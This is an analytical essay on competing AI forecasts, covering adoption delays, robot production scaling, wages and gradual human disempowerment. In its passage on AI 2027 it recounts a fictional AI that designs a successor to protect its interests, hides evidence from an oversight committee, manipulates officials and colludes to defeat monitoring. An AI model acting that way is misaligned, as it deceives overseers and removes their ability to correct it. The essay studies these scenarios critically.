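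These stages take different amounts of time because they depend on different people. A laboratory can train a new model in months, but a law firm has to retrain its staff, and a regulator may have to write new rules. Suppose a model takes one year to develop, a good product two more, and widespread adoption another ten. If AI makes the first step ten times faster, the whole process takes just over twelve years instead of thirteen.

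The electrification of factories is the usual precedent. Rothschild and colleagues note that early factories got only modest gains from replacing their steam engines with electric motors. Productivity surged once owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which they could do because machines no longer had to stand in rows along a shaft driven by one engine. Commercial electricity dates from the early 1880s, but the surge in American factories didn't come until the 1920s.

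They see similar obstacles for AI agents. Firms keep data in forms that software can't use reliably, and their systems assume that a person will read a screen and fill in a form. Large firms can afford to rebuild these systems but have little reason to disrupt a profitable business, while new firms have more reason but less money. A firm that rebuilds pays for data, software and training before it sees the benefits, so its measured productivity can stagnate or fall and then rise. Economists call this a productivity J-curve.

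Impressive demonstrations can hide how much of this work remains. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the prompt, code or logs. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, and public examples exist, so the agents may have copied or remembered a lot. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods. An employer would still need to know whether agents can build new software that its customers want.

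A delay in adopting AI is easier to explain than to estimate. Electricity needed wires, generators and new buildings, but most offices already have the computers and internet connections that an AI agent uses, so the law firm in Jotwell's example could try the tool tomorrow. If institutions are the main constraint, the length of the delay depends on how much pressure they are under to change. That pressure may be greater than it was with past technologies, which could not do a lawyer's whole job.

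### The reply from the fast side

In fast scenarios, an AI able to work like a remote employee wouldn't require firms to reorganise. A firm could take it on much as it takes on a contractor, because it could read the company's email, join video calls, use the same software as everyone else and ask a colleague when it got stuck. Leopold Aschenbrenner called this a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness*, and thought it could make the economic effects of AI arrive suddenly. Firms might spend years getting little from weaker systems that take a lot of work to integrate, then benefit quickly from the first one that takes almost none.

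This would remove many obstacles involving software and office routines, but not those involving responsibility. A client can sue a human contractor who makes an expensive mistake, and employers usually give new staff more authority as they earn trust. If a firm takes on 1,000 copies of one model, they may also all make the same mistake. Hospitals and banks therefore have reason to be cautious, while a company that answers routine customer emails has much less to lose.

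The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, also expects superintelligence to remove obstacles that seem fixed today. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks current claims about what AI can't do would not apply to the resulting systems. Such a system could plan how to redesign a factory or persuade a government to change the rules. But someone who doubts that self-improvement will go that far has no reason to accept the conclusion about factories.

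Alexander gives an economic reason for governments to cooperate. If fast automation brings growth of 50% a year and cautious automation only 25%, a cautious country will fall behind a faster rival. After five years, the faster economy would be 7.6 times its original size and the cautious one about three times. That is a strong incentive, but governments often give up growth to protect existing interests. For example, many cities with very expensive housing still restrict building.

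The two camps have tried to work out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. It begins with their differences, which are that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual improvement from year to year.

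An AI-generated abstract of the article lists several views that both sides share. They expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029 and to be unsuitable until then where errors are unacceptable, although they expect its economic impact to be comparable to the internet's. They agree that alignment is unsolved, so AI should not control critical systems on its own. They think developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and governments should be able to track progress and prevent unmonitored self-improvement. They also want useful AI to spread through the economy.

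The forecast for 2029 is surprising because AI 2027 describes superintelligence arriving in 2027. The abstract probably makes the forecast sound firmer than the AI 2027 team intended, since they still saw a substantial chance of a superhuman coder before 2029. Still, the agreement narrows the dispute to how long AI will stay fairly ordinary. Both camps expect it to spread through the economy in a fairly ordinary way while it does. Before the joint article appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

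### Newman's objection to learning in the laboratory

Steve Newman, who co-created the program that became Google Docs, doubts that AI could become good at everything without years of real-world experience. His analysis of *AI 2027*, *When Decades Become Days* (Second Thoughts), notes that AI research in the scenario eventually runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. At that speed, a decade of progress takes about a day and a half, which leaves no time to release a system, see how it fails and fix it. Nearly all the learning has to happen in simulations and automated tests.

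Newman's example of slower learning is Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which goes back about 20 years. Waymo rented a car park next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, where its cars could wait overnight. When many cars arrived at once, they honked at one another. Nobody had anticipated this, and the company found out only because it was running a large fleet in a real city. But AI in the scenario has to become superhuman at business strategy with little chance to run a business, and superhuman at biology with little help from biologists.

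Lifland answered part of this objection by telling Newman that large programming projects require fuzzy skills, such as choosing an approach or noticing that it isn't working, and that these skills should carry over to other jobs. Newman accepts that this is possible. If the skills don't carry over, he expects AI research to be harder to automate, and every other field might then need further work.

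The honking cars are a weaker example than they seem, because the problem was hard to predict but not obviously hard to fix. An AI company could also learn from millions of users at once, and the software in *AI 2027* reaches the public before the robots do. Wide use shortens the wait for rare events but not for slow outcomes, such as whether a patient is still healthy five years after treatment or whether a new business strategy works. *AI 2027* still has new medicines moving through the American drug regulator at a speed that is unprecedented but "excruciatingly slow".

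Newman adds that surprises usually slow a complicated project down. He cites the Google engineer Jeff Dean's rule that a large computer system generally needs a redesign each time it grows a hundredfold. The projected 2,500-fold speedup in research is 25 times larger than that. The forecast behind *AI 2027* includes time for unexpected delays, but Newman questions whether it includes enough, and there is no past case of such a speedup to check it against.

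### Building a million robots a month

Even an AI that had learned everything would need machines for physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, but there are few of them. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, though the robots were mostly for research and marketing.

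In *AI 2027*, America and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive red tape and AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move there for high pay and build factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.

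The precedent is the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Alexander describes Willow Run, a bomber factory that Ford built for the American government. It was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government's request. The project had almost unlimited money and official support, and could rely on Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would get the same advantages. He points out that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

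Denain and Rivière collected growth rates for several industries before and after a sudden rise in demand. They also consider a case in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Making a million a month, or 12 million a year, would require a 60-fold increase. The last column below shows how long that increase would take at each industry's faster rate.

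| Industry | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Time to grow 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 2.7 years |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 2.7 years |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 4.0 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 6.3 years |
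| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 7.7 years |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 14.7 years |

At American wartime rates, converting the economy would take roughly three to four years, but in *AI 2027* it takes about one. The team assumes that a million superintelligences could do it about five times as fast as people did, which would cut the time to between six and ten months. The wartime record therefore supports the story's robot numbers only if that factor of five is right, and the team calls it a reasonable but very uncertain guess. Alexander describes the assumption as superintelligences doing in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three, and admits he is sceptical.

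Some delays would be hard to shorten through better planning. Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. New factories in most Western countries take two years or more. A superintelligence could design the plant and order the equipment faster, and the zones would remove the wait for permits, but workers would still have to pour concrete, install machines and test them.

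Parts are another limit. Each major joint in a humanoid needs a reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Current factories make enough high-precision reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so a million robots a month would need 24 times as many if they were humanoids. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible by 2030 if demand surges. *AI 2027* requires a similar increase two years earlier. Labour is less of a problem, because factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and at most 120,000 operating staff.

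Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and think that more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. They assume that ordinary human managers run the process, and their estimates mostly leave out robots that build other robots. The figures are therefore a baseline for the fast scenario but don't test its assumption about superintelligence.

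Todd gives a higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He estimates that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year within five years, though it could take much longer. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and an ordinary car weighs as much as about 15 humanoids, so the total is plausible by weight. Readers objected that a robot has many more joints and motors than a car of the same weight, and that the batteries for a billion robots might need ten times the world's lithium production. Another reader guessed that superintelligence could reach that rate within about a year.

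*AI 2027* also uses weight to argue that a robot economy could copy itself in less than a year. By comparing Tesla's Shanghai factory with the Empire State Building, the team estimates that the factory weighs well under a million tons, yet it produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But a car factory mostly assembles parts that other companies make from steel, plastic and lithium. A robot economy would also have to copy the steelworks, mines and power stations, so the comparison makes fast doubling look easier than it is. The team replies that the zones could use the human economy's mines and suppliers at first.

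### What happens to wages

Machines that can do every job don't have to leave everyone unemployed. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring him, because typing takes time she could spend on legal work. He has a comparative advantage in typing because he gives up less valuable work to do it. If chips are scarce, people could likewise have a comparative advantage over AI in some jobs. AI would do the most valuable work and leave those jobs to people, even if it could do them better.

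Comparative advantage explains why people could still find work, but it doesn't guarantee them good pay. An employer has no reason to pay a person more than it would cost to have an AI do the same work, so the limit on wages depends on the price of computing power. Suppose drug companies want chips so badly that renting enough of them to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $50. The bookkeeper could then earn up to $50 an hour. If new factories make chips plentiful and the rent falls to $2, the limit on her pay also falls to $2, even if she is just as good at her job.

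Todd roughly estimates that an hour of AI work costs $10 with the most expensive version of OpenAI's o1 model. He starts from the 300 or so tokens (short pieces of words) that a person can read or write in a minute, then allows ten times as many for video and checking, which comes to 180,000 tokens an hour. According to *AI 2027*, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about 50-fold a year on average. At that rate, $10 would fall to $2 in about five months. But o1 could not do most jobs, and a model that can may cost much more at first.

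Physical work could become cheap too, though more slowly. Todd starts with robots that cost about $100,000 each and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings would cut the price to about $10,000. A robot that works 20 hours a day for three years would then cost 46 cents an hour. One reader thought maintenance might cost 220% of the purchase price with such heavy use, which would raise the hardware cost to about $1.50 an hour, before electricity and software. Even with expensive repairs, the robot would be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country.

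The limit applies only when the machine does the same work. Many people want a human priest or tennis opponent, and the law may require a human judge. Pay for these jobs could hold steady or even rise as incomes grow elsewhere. But it could fall there too if millions of people from other occupations compete for them.

*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, models the long-run economy on the assumption that enough computing power can do all valuable work. Some work is a bottleneck, which means the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and the rest is useful but not essential to growth. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. Workers don't necessarily earn less than they do now, but their share of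 national income falls towards zero because nearly all growth comes from computers.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually take over more complex ones. The effect on wages depends on how many very complex tasks exist. If there are always enough of them that machines cannot yet do, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse.

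In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can also fall before full automation. When machines take over many tasks quickly, displaced workers compete for the remaining ones, which pushes pay down. New equipment can support wages by making those workers more productive, but only if companies invest fast enough. A slow transition can therefore raise wages for years before they collapse, so rising pay early on would not show that the predicted collapse was wrong.

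The date when human labour is no longer worth hiring depends on what machines cost as well as what they can do. Scenario writers have to forecast when machines will become cheaper than particular groups of workers, because a wage too low to live on in Boston might still attract workers somewhere poorer. Governments could support people whose wages fall, as in *AI 2027*, where citizens receive a luxurious basic income. However, people whose work nobody needs may find it harder to defend that income.

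### What firms and workers showed in 2026

American firms are adopting AI at a moderate pace. The share that reported using it in response to the same Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, it would take more than four and a half years for half of firms to use AI. But a firm that drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that has automated a department, so these figures are weak evidence of how deeply AI has changed the work.

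McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for changes before they benefit, both predict a delay between wider use and higher profits. The flat share therefore can't show whether large gains will follow.

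Programming is a stronger test of the fast view, because AI is unusually good at it and teams have already begun to reorganise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and demand for new programs is limited. If most of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing it, a scenario shouldn't assume that faster work in other jobs will produce equally large gains in output.

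The labour market has not changed much overall. In the essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI could explain the gap if it does the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. However, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Many exposed jobs are in software, so both explanations predict fewer openings for young programmers. A similar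 gap in exposed jobs outside technology would be better evidence that AI is responsible.

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence of rapid economic change. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August, up from $6 billion in 2024. A comment on Second Thoughts put the leading AI companies' revenue at 80% of what *AI 2027* had predicted.

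Together, the two companies take in about $105 billion a year worldwide, equal to around 1% of what American employers pay in wages. The growth rate matters more than the current level. If revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would approach a trillion dollars, and customers are unlikely to pay that much for minor help such as drafting emails. Some current customers are startups spending their investors' money, and others are firms that are still experimenting. They will eventually need to make a profit, so revenue can't keep tripling for long while only 37% of companies see any effect on profit.

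## Explaining how people stop making the decisions

If a scenario ends with humans no longer in charge, the writer has to explain why people handed over decisions and why they didn't take them back when things went wrong. A bank can buy a lot of AI work and still have its own staff decide who gets a loan, even if its model may predict defaults better than any loan officer. The model can make lending decisions only if someone gives it that power, through a policy, a contract or a habit that nobody challenges.

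Some writers describe gradual disempowerment, in which people hand decisions to machines because machines decide faster and more cheaply. Others describe leaders who come to trust an AI system that secretly pursues its own aims.

### From advice to authority at a bank

Authority can move from people to AI in five steps. An imaginary bank might go through them like this:

1. AI advises. A loan officer spends 20 minutes on each application, considers the model's score along with everything else, and decides 24 cases in an eight-hour day.
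2. People approve by habit. The score is usually right, so the bank gives her 240 cases a day. With two minutes for each, she almost always accepts the recommendation.
3. People review only exceptions. The model decides most cases alone and sends her the 2% it is least sure about. She no longer sees the cases where it is confident and wrong.
4. People keep the title but cannot judge the decision. The experienced officers have retired, and their successors have never assessed an application unaided. The head of lending still signs the reports, but she needs another AI system to tell her whether the loans are sound.
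5. People cannot take it back. The bank's pricing and fraud checks depend on instant decisions, nobody remembers how to do the work, and competitors would take its customers while it relearned.

The early steps are ordinary delegation and may be good for customers. A manager doesn't check every loan that a human officer approves either. If she doubts his judgment, though, she can ask another experienced officer to review the loan, and by step four no experienced officers are left.

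*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research lab of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a scoring system to help firms avoid this. In one example, the paper divides loan origination into five tasks and calculates the share of working time AI has taken over. At 80% or more, the system gives a warning, unless the law requires a person somewhere in the process. If AI does all five tasks, the share is 100% and the system gives the warning. If regulations require a person to supervise underwriting, the share is exactly 80%, but the system gives no warning because of the legal requirement.

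The rule assumes that the bank can return to human decisions as long as the law requires a person to be involved. But the officer at step two meets that requirement while approving almost everything. The lab does include lost expertise in a separate score, which by default rises by 0.03 a year as AI handles the routine cases. A senior role in one example starts at 0.56, so it would pass the danger threshold of 0.70 in just under five years. These numbers come from the lab's own judgement and invented job profiles, so they don't measure how fast bankers lose their skills.

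In another example, bringing human oversight back to a British loan-approval role costs €200,000, which a large bank could easily afford. The bank could also hire loan officers from a competitor that still trains them. Step five becomes a serious problem only when most of the industry has automated and nobody is left to hire.

### Why institutions have served people

In Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, something similar happens to whole societies. Their argument has six premises:

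1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
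5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The second premise is the least familiar, because no society has run without human labour. American workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. People earn money by being useful, and firms decide what to produce based on how they spend it. If wages disappear, households will need another source of income, or firms will produce for someone else.

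States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing most citizens, so citizens have less influence.

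Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

Ideas have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that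 machines can preserve a cultural pattern, but Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining.

#### How one failure spreads to the others

Governments can regulate markets, and voters can replace governments, so one system might correct another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

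Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can afford food and rent again, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer needs their taxes. This weakens their political influence, which they need to protect their income.

The paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share that people direct falls from 90% to 20%. People then control 200 units instead of 90, but AI systems direct most of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and people might not notice it because they are getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

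The absolute version requires much stronger assumptions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to gain an extreme amount of power, and calls the case for expecting this speculative. A writer who needs only the relative version can assume that AI gains much less power.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about bargaining power. They argue that states and companies will lose any incentive to care about ordinary people once AI removes the economy's need for them, and they call this loss the "intelligence curse".

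Money buys factories more easily than talent, because talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI would remove these obstacles, because an owner could make as many copies of the best AI researcher as the available chips allow and assign them to any task. Owners of capital would then replace workers instead of having to attract them. People without capital would lose the power to strike, demand better pay or leave and start a competitor.

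A basic income would give people money but would not restore this power. Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would redistribute wealth on a large scale. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They expect the people who hold capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage permanently, so that a family's status might depend on having had an uncle who worked at OpenAI. The historical record is better evidence that wealth would stay concentrated than that democracy would end, because very unequal countries can still hold free elections.

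The intelligence curse also leaves some people in charge, because the owners of AI could become more powerful than anyone today. A scenario in which no human makes the important decisions needs a further step in which the owners lose control too.

### How leaders hand over power in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, people start deferring to AI before the committee of company and government representatives votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's executives ask Agent-3 how to allocate resources and deal with the government. They are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice turns out well. By September 2027, Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily operations and runs its cybersecurity. Safety staff want to stop using it, but that would remove the company's best defence against Chinese hackers.

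In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 has access to the company's messages, works out what evidence would make the committee stop, and keeps that evidence from it. By December, senior politicians and military leaders with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing both a laptop and a best friend.

By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they set aside their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions. Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. In 2029 leaders still appear to be in charge, but they no longer really make the decisions.

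In *AI 2027*, American leaders go within about a year from taking an AI's advice to being unable to take power back. The bank in the earlier example might take decades to reach that point, because its experienced staff would first have to retire. The officials in *AI 2027* lose the ability to judge decisions much sooner because the AI quickly becomes far better than they are and controls what they know.

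The officials' trust is understandable but poorly founded. A hundred good recommendations on short-term problems show that an adviser is competent where results appear quickly. They are little evidence of what it would do if it could gain by betraying its users, and more of them wouldn't settle the question, because an adviser with hidden aims would also give good advice until it had that chance.

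AI 2027 suggests that its story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the handover easier to believe, but the story also requires the monitoring of Agent-5 to fail completely. Some of the older models that check Agent-5 are obsolete, and Agent-4 is secretly helping it. A government that consulted AI systems from several competing companies would be harder to deceive.

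Gradual delegation could also make a sudden takeover easier. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author says this is a large part of why the subject interests him. An AI system with hidden aims would have less left to take over if people had already given it control of a company's accounts, security and hiring.

### Whether competition forces people to let go

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that don't. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi adds a premise he thinks their paper leaves unstated. He expects owners to set up AI systems to act on their own because this is more efficient, and thinks owners who refuse will fall behind.

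The strength of this pressure depends on how much a human check costs and how long it takes. If a loan officer costs the bank €30 an hour, a 20-minute review costs €10. A bank that expects to earn thousands of euros from a mortgage can afford that indefinitely, but a lender that makes €2 on a small instant loan can't. In financial trading, even a few seconds' delay could make a human check useless.

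Zvi doubts that human checks would help much anyway. He expects that reviewers will know the AI makes better decisions than they do and will risk losing their jobs if they slow it down. A bank might therefore keep its officer because she costs little and rarely changes anything. Under competition, the bank is more likely to remove an officer who often overrules the model, because every mistaken refusal loses a good customer.

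A law can reduce the pressure by applying to every competitor. The Santander lab's system gives the British loan-approval role a regulatory risk of 0.85, above the system's limit of 0.70, so it recommends human supervision even where full automation would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest mandatory human oversight for important decisions. Zvi thinks such rules would be expensive and hard to enforce across borders, and that AI systems could pay people to act as fronts. He also thinks restricting AI's use would be harder than pausing its development. But governments often regulate use without stopping research, as they do with medicines, and a bank that lends to local customers can't easily escape its regulator.

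Owners might also keep control without understanding what their companies do. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author admits he has very little sense of what his own stocks are doing. A commenter replies that companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests, and asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if AI ran the companies. Zvi answers that many people will deliberately make AI systems autonomous, so owning a system won't always mean controlling it.

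The commenter is right that delegating decisions doesn't by itself take away anyone's property. However, shareholders get their profits because auditors, directors and courts enforce their rights. If those institutions also depend on AI that nobody can check, ownership becomes less secure. A scenario in which shareholders lose control has to show these protections failing or a government taking the property.

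### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Another commenter in the same discussion doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if companies could cheaply make AI do what its users intend. People don't want to lose control, the commenter argues, so they could ask their AI systems whether that was about to happen and what to do about it.

A commenter replying in the discussion argues that AI that satisfies foolish preferences won't make people wise, and calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". A mayor might ask for help winning the next election and never ask what her city will be like in 20 years. An AI that raised the subject anyway would be following its developer's idea of what is good for her. A third commenter argues that it might be enough for some people to listen. If only 1% did, humanity might keep a hundredth of the influence it could have had, a huge loss but not a total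 one.

Corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would certainly help against a system like Agent-5. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks corrigibility would solve the problem, but the bank at step five could have a perfectly corrigible model and still be unable to switch it off, because nobody could process the loans without it.

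Aligned AI also gives more power to whoever controls it. A president with a loyal AI army would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Successfully aligning AI makes humans as a group less likely to lose control, but it could help a few people take control from everyone else.

### Whether people would resist in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. Workers have resisted new technology before: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals AI displaces may be better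 able to organise than earlier workers were.

Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies, so society could split into hostile camps. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while China's government could control how fast AI spreads. He therefore thinks disempowerment is unlikely to be "global and permanent", which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

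This is a good reason to include conflict in a scenario, but the examples show that resistance has limits. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. If studios could make equally popular films without writers, a strike would cost them nothing. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before most people have lost their jobs, when many may not yet see a reason to protest.

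Voters can change a government without going on strike. A commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for "AI gods". This is a strong objection to a scenario in which a democracy lets its citizens starve, but a weaker one to relative disempowerment, because voters who are getting richer every year may see nothing to campaign against. It also holds only if the winner can make the civil service, the police and the army carry out the promise.

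### How much people already hand over

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, show how approval can become a habit. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

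Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This suggests that having a qualified person check the answer is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. The study doesn't show how many patients would be harmed in practice, because a real hospital would probably not keep a system that made mistakes 30% of the time.

Programmers who use AI agents are already moving towards reviewing exceptions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with closer attention to signs of trouble. This may work well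 in programming, where a test can quickly reveal a mistake, but less well in lending, where a bad loan may take years to default.

Most people who chat with AI don't appear to hand over their judgement completely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, about one in 2,100 their value judgements, and about one in 6,000 their actions, such as sending a personal message exactly as Claude wrote it. These figures measure potential harm in single conversations, so they could miss someone who relies on AI a little more each month.

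Some evidence also suggests that people lose skills when AI does part of their job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

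The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose some skill, they lost it within months, much faster than retirements leave the imaginary bank without experienced loan officers. But these doctors were still working and could practise without AI, whereas a bank whose loan officers had all retired would have to train new ones from the beginning.

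## Writing out what companies and governments do

Scenario writers have to choose how people react to AI's abilities, because they can't work this out from trend lines or from estimates of the abilities themselves. If a company's AI does research 50 times as fast as its staff, the company might publish the results, hide them or shut the system down. A rival government might try to steal the system or bomb the datacentre.

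The *AI 2027* team wrote its scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw away many drafts. The team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. It reached the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

The team found the race ending most plausible. The slowdown ending is their best guess at how humans could stay in control, given what has already gone wrong by October 2027. Readers who see the two endings side by side could easily think they are equally likely.

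More than 100 people gave the team feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) consulted outsiders more formally, presenting drafts to an independent group of experts in structured sessions after sorting its combinations of answers. Its five finished scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations develop the most advanced systems. CFG also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, so any agreement between CFG's scenarios and AI 2027 is not fully independent.

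Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares writing a scenario forward one step at a time to the planning fallacy, the habit of scheduling a project as though nothing will go wrong. In any given month, he notes in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, most likely no war starts and no chief executive goes to prison. Over 30 months, something of that kind probably will happen, and it is more likely to delay AI than to speed it up. A writer can't easily fix this, because adding a particular war makes the story feel more realistic but less likely to come true. Harms therefore expects people to look back on *AI 2027* as too fast.

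### How a tabletop exercise runs

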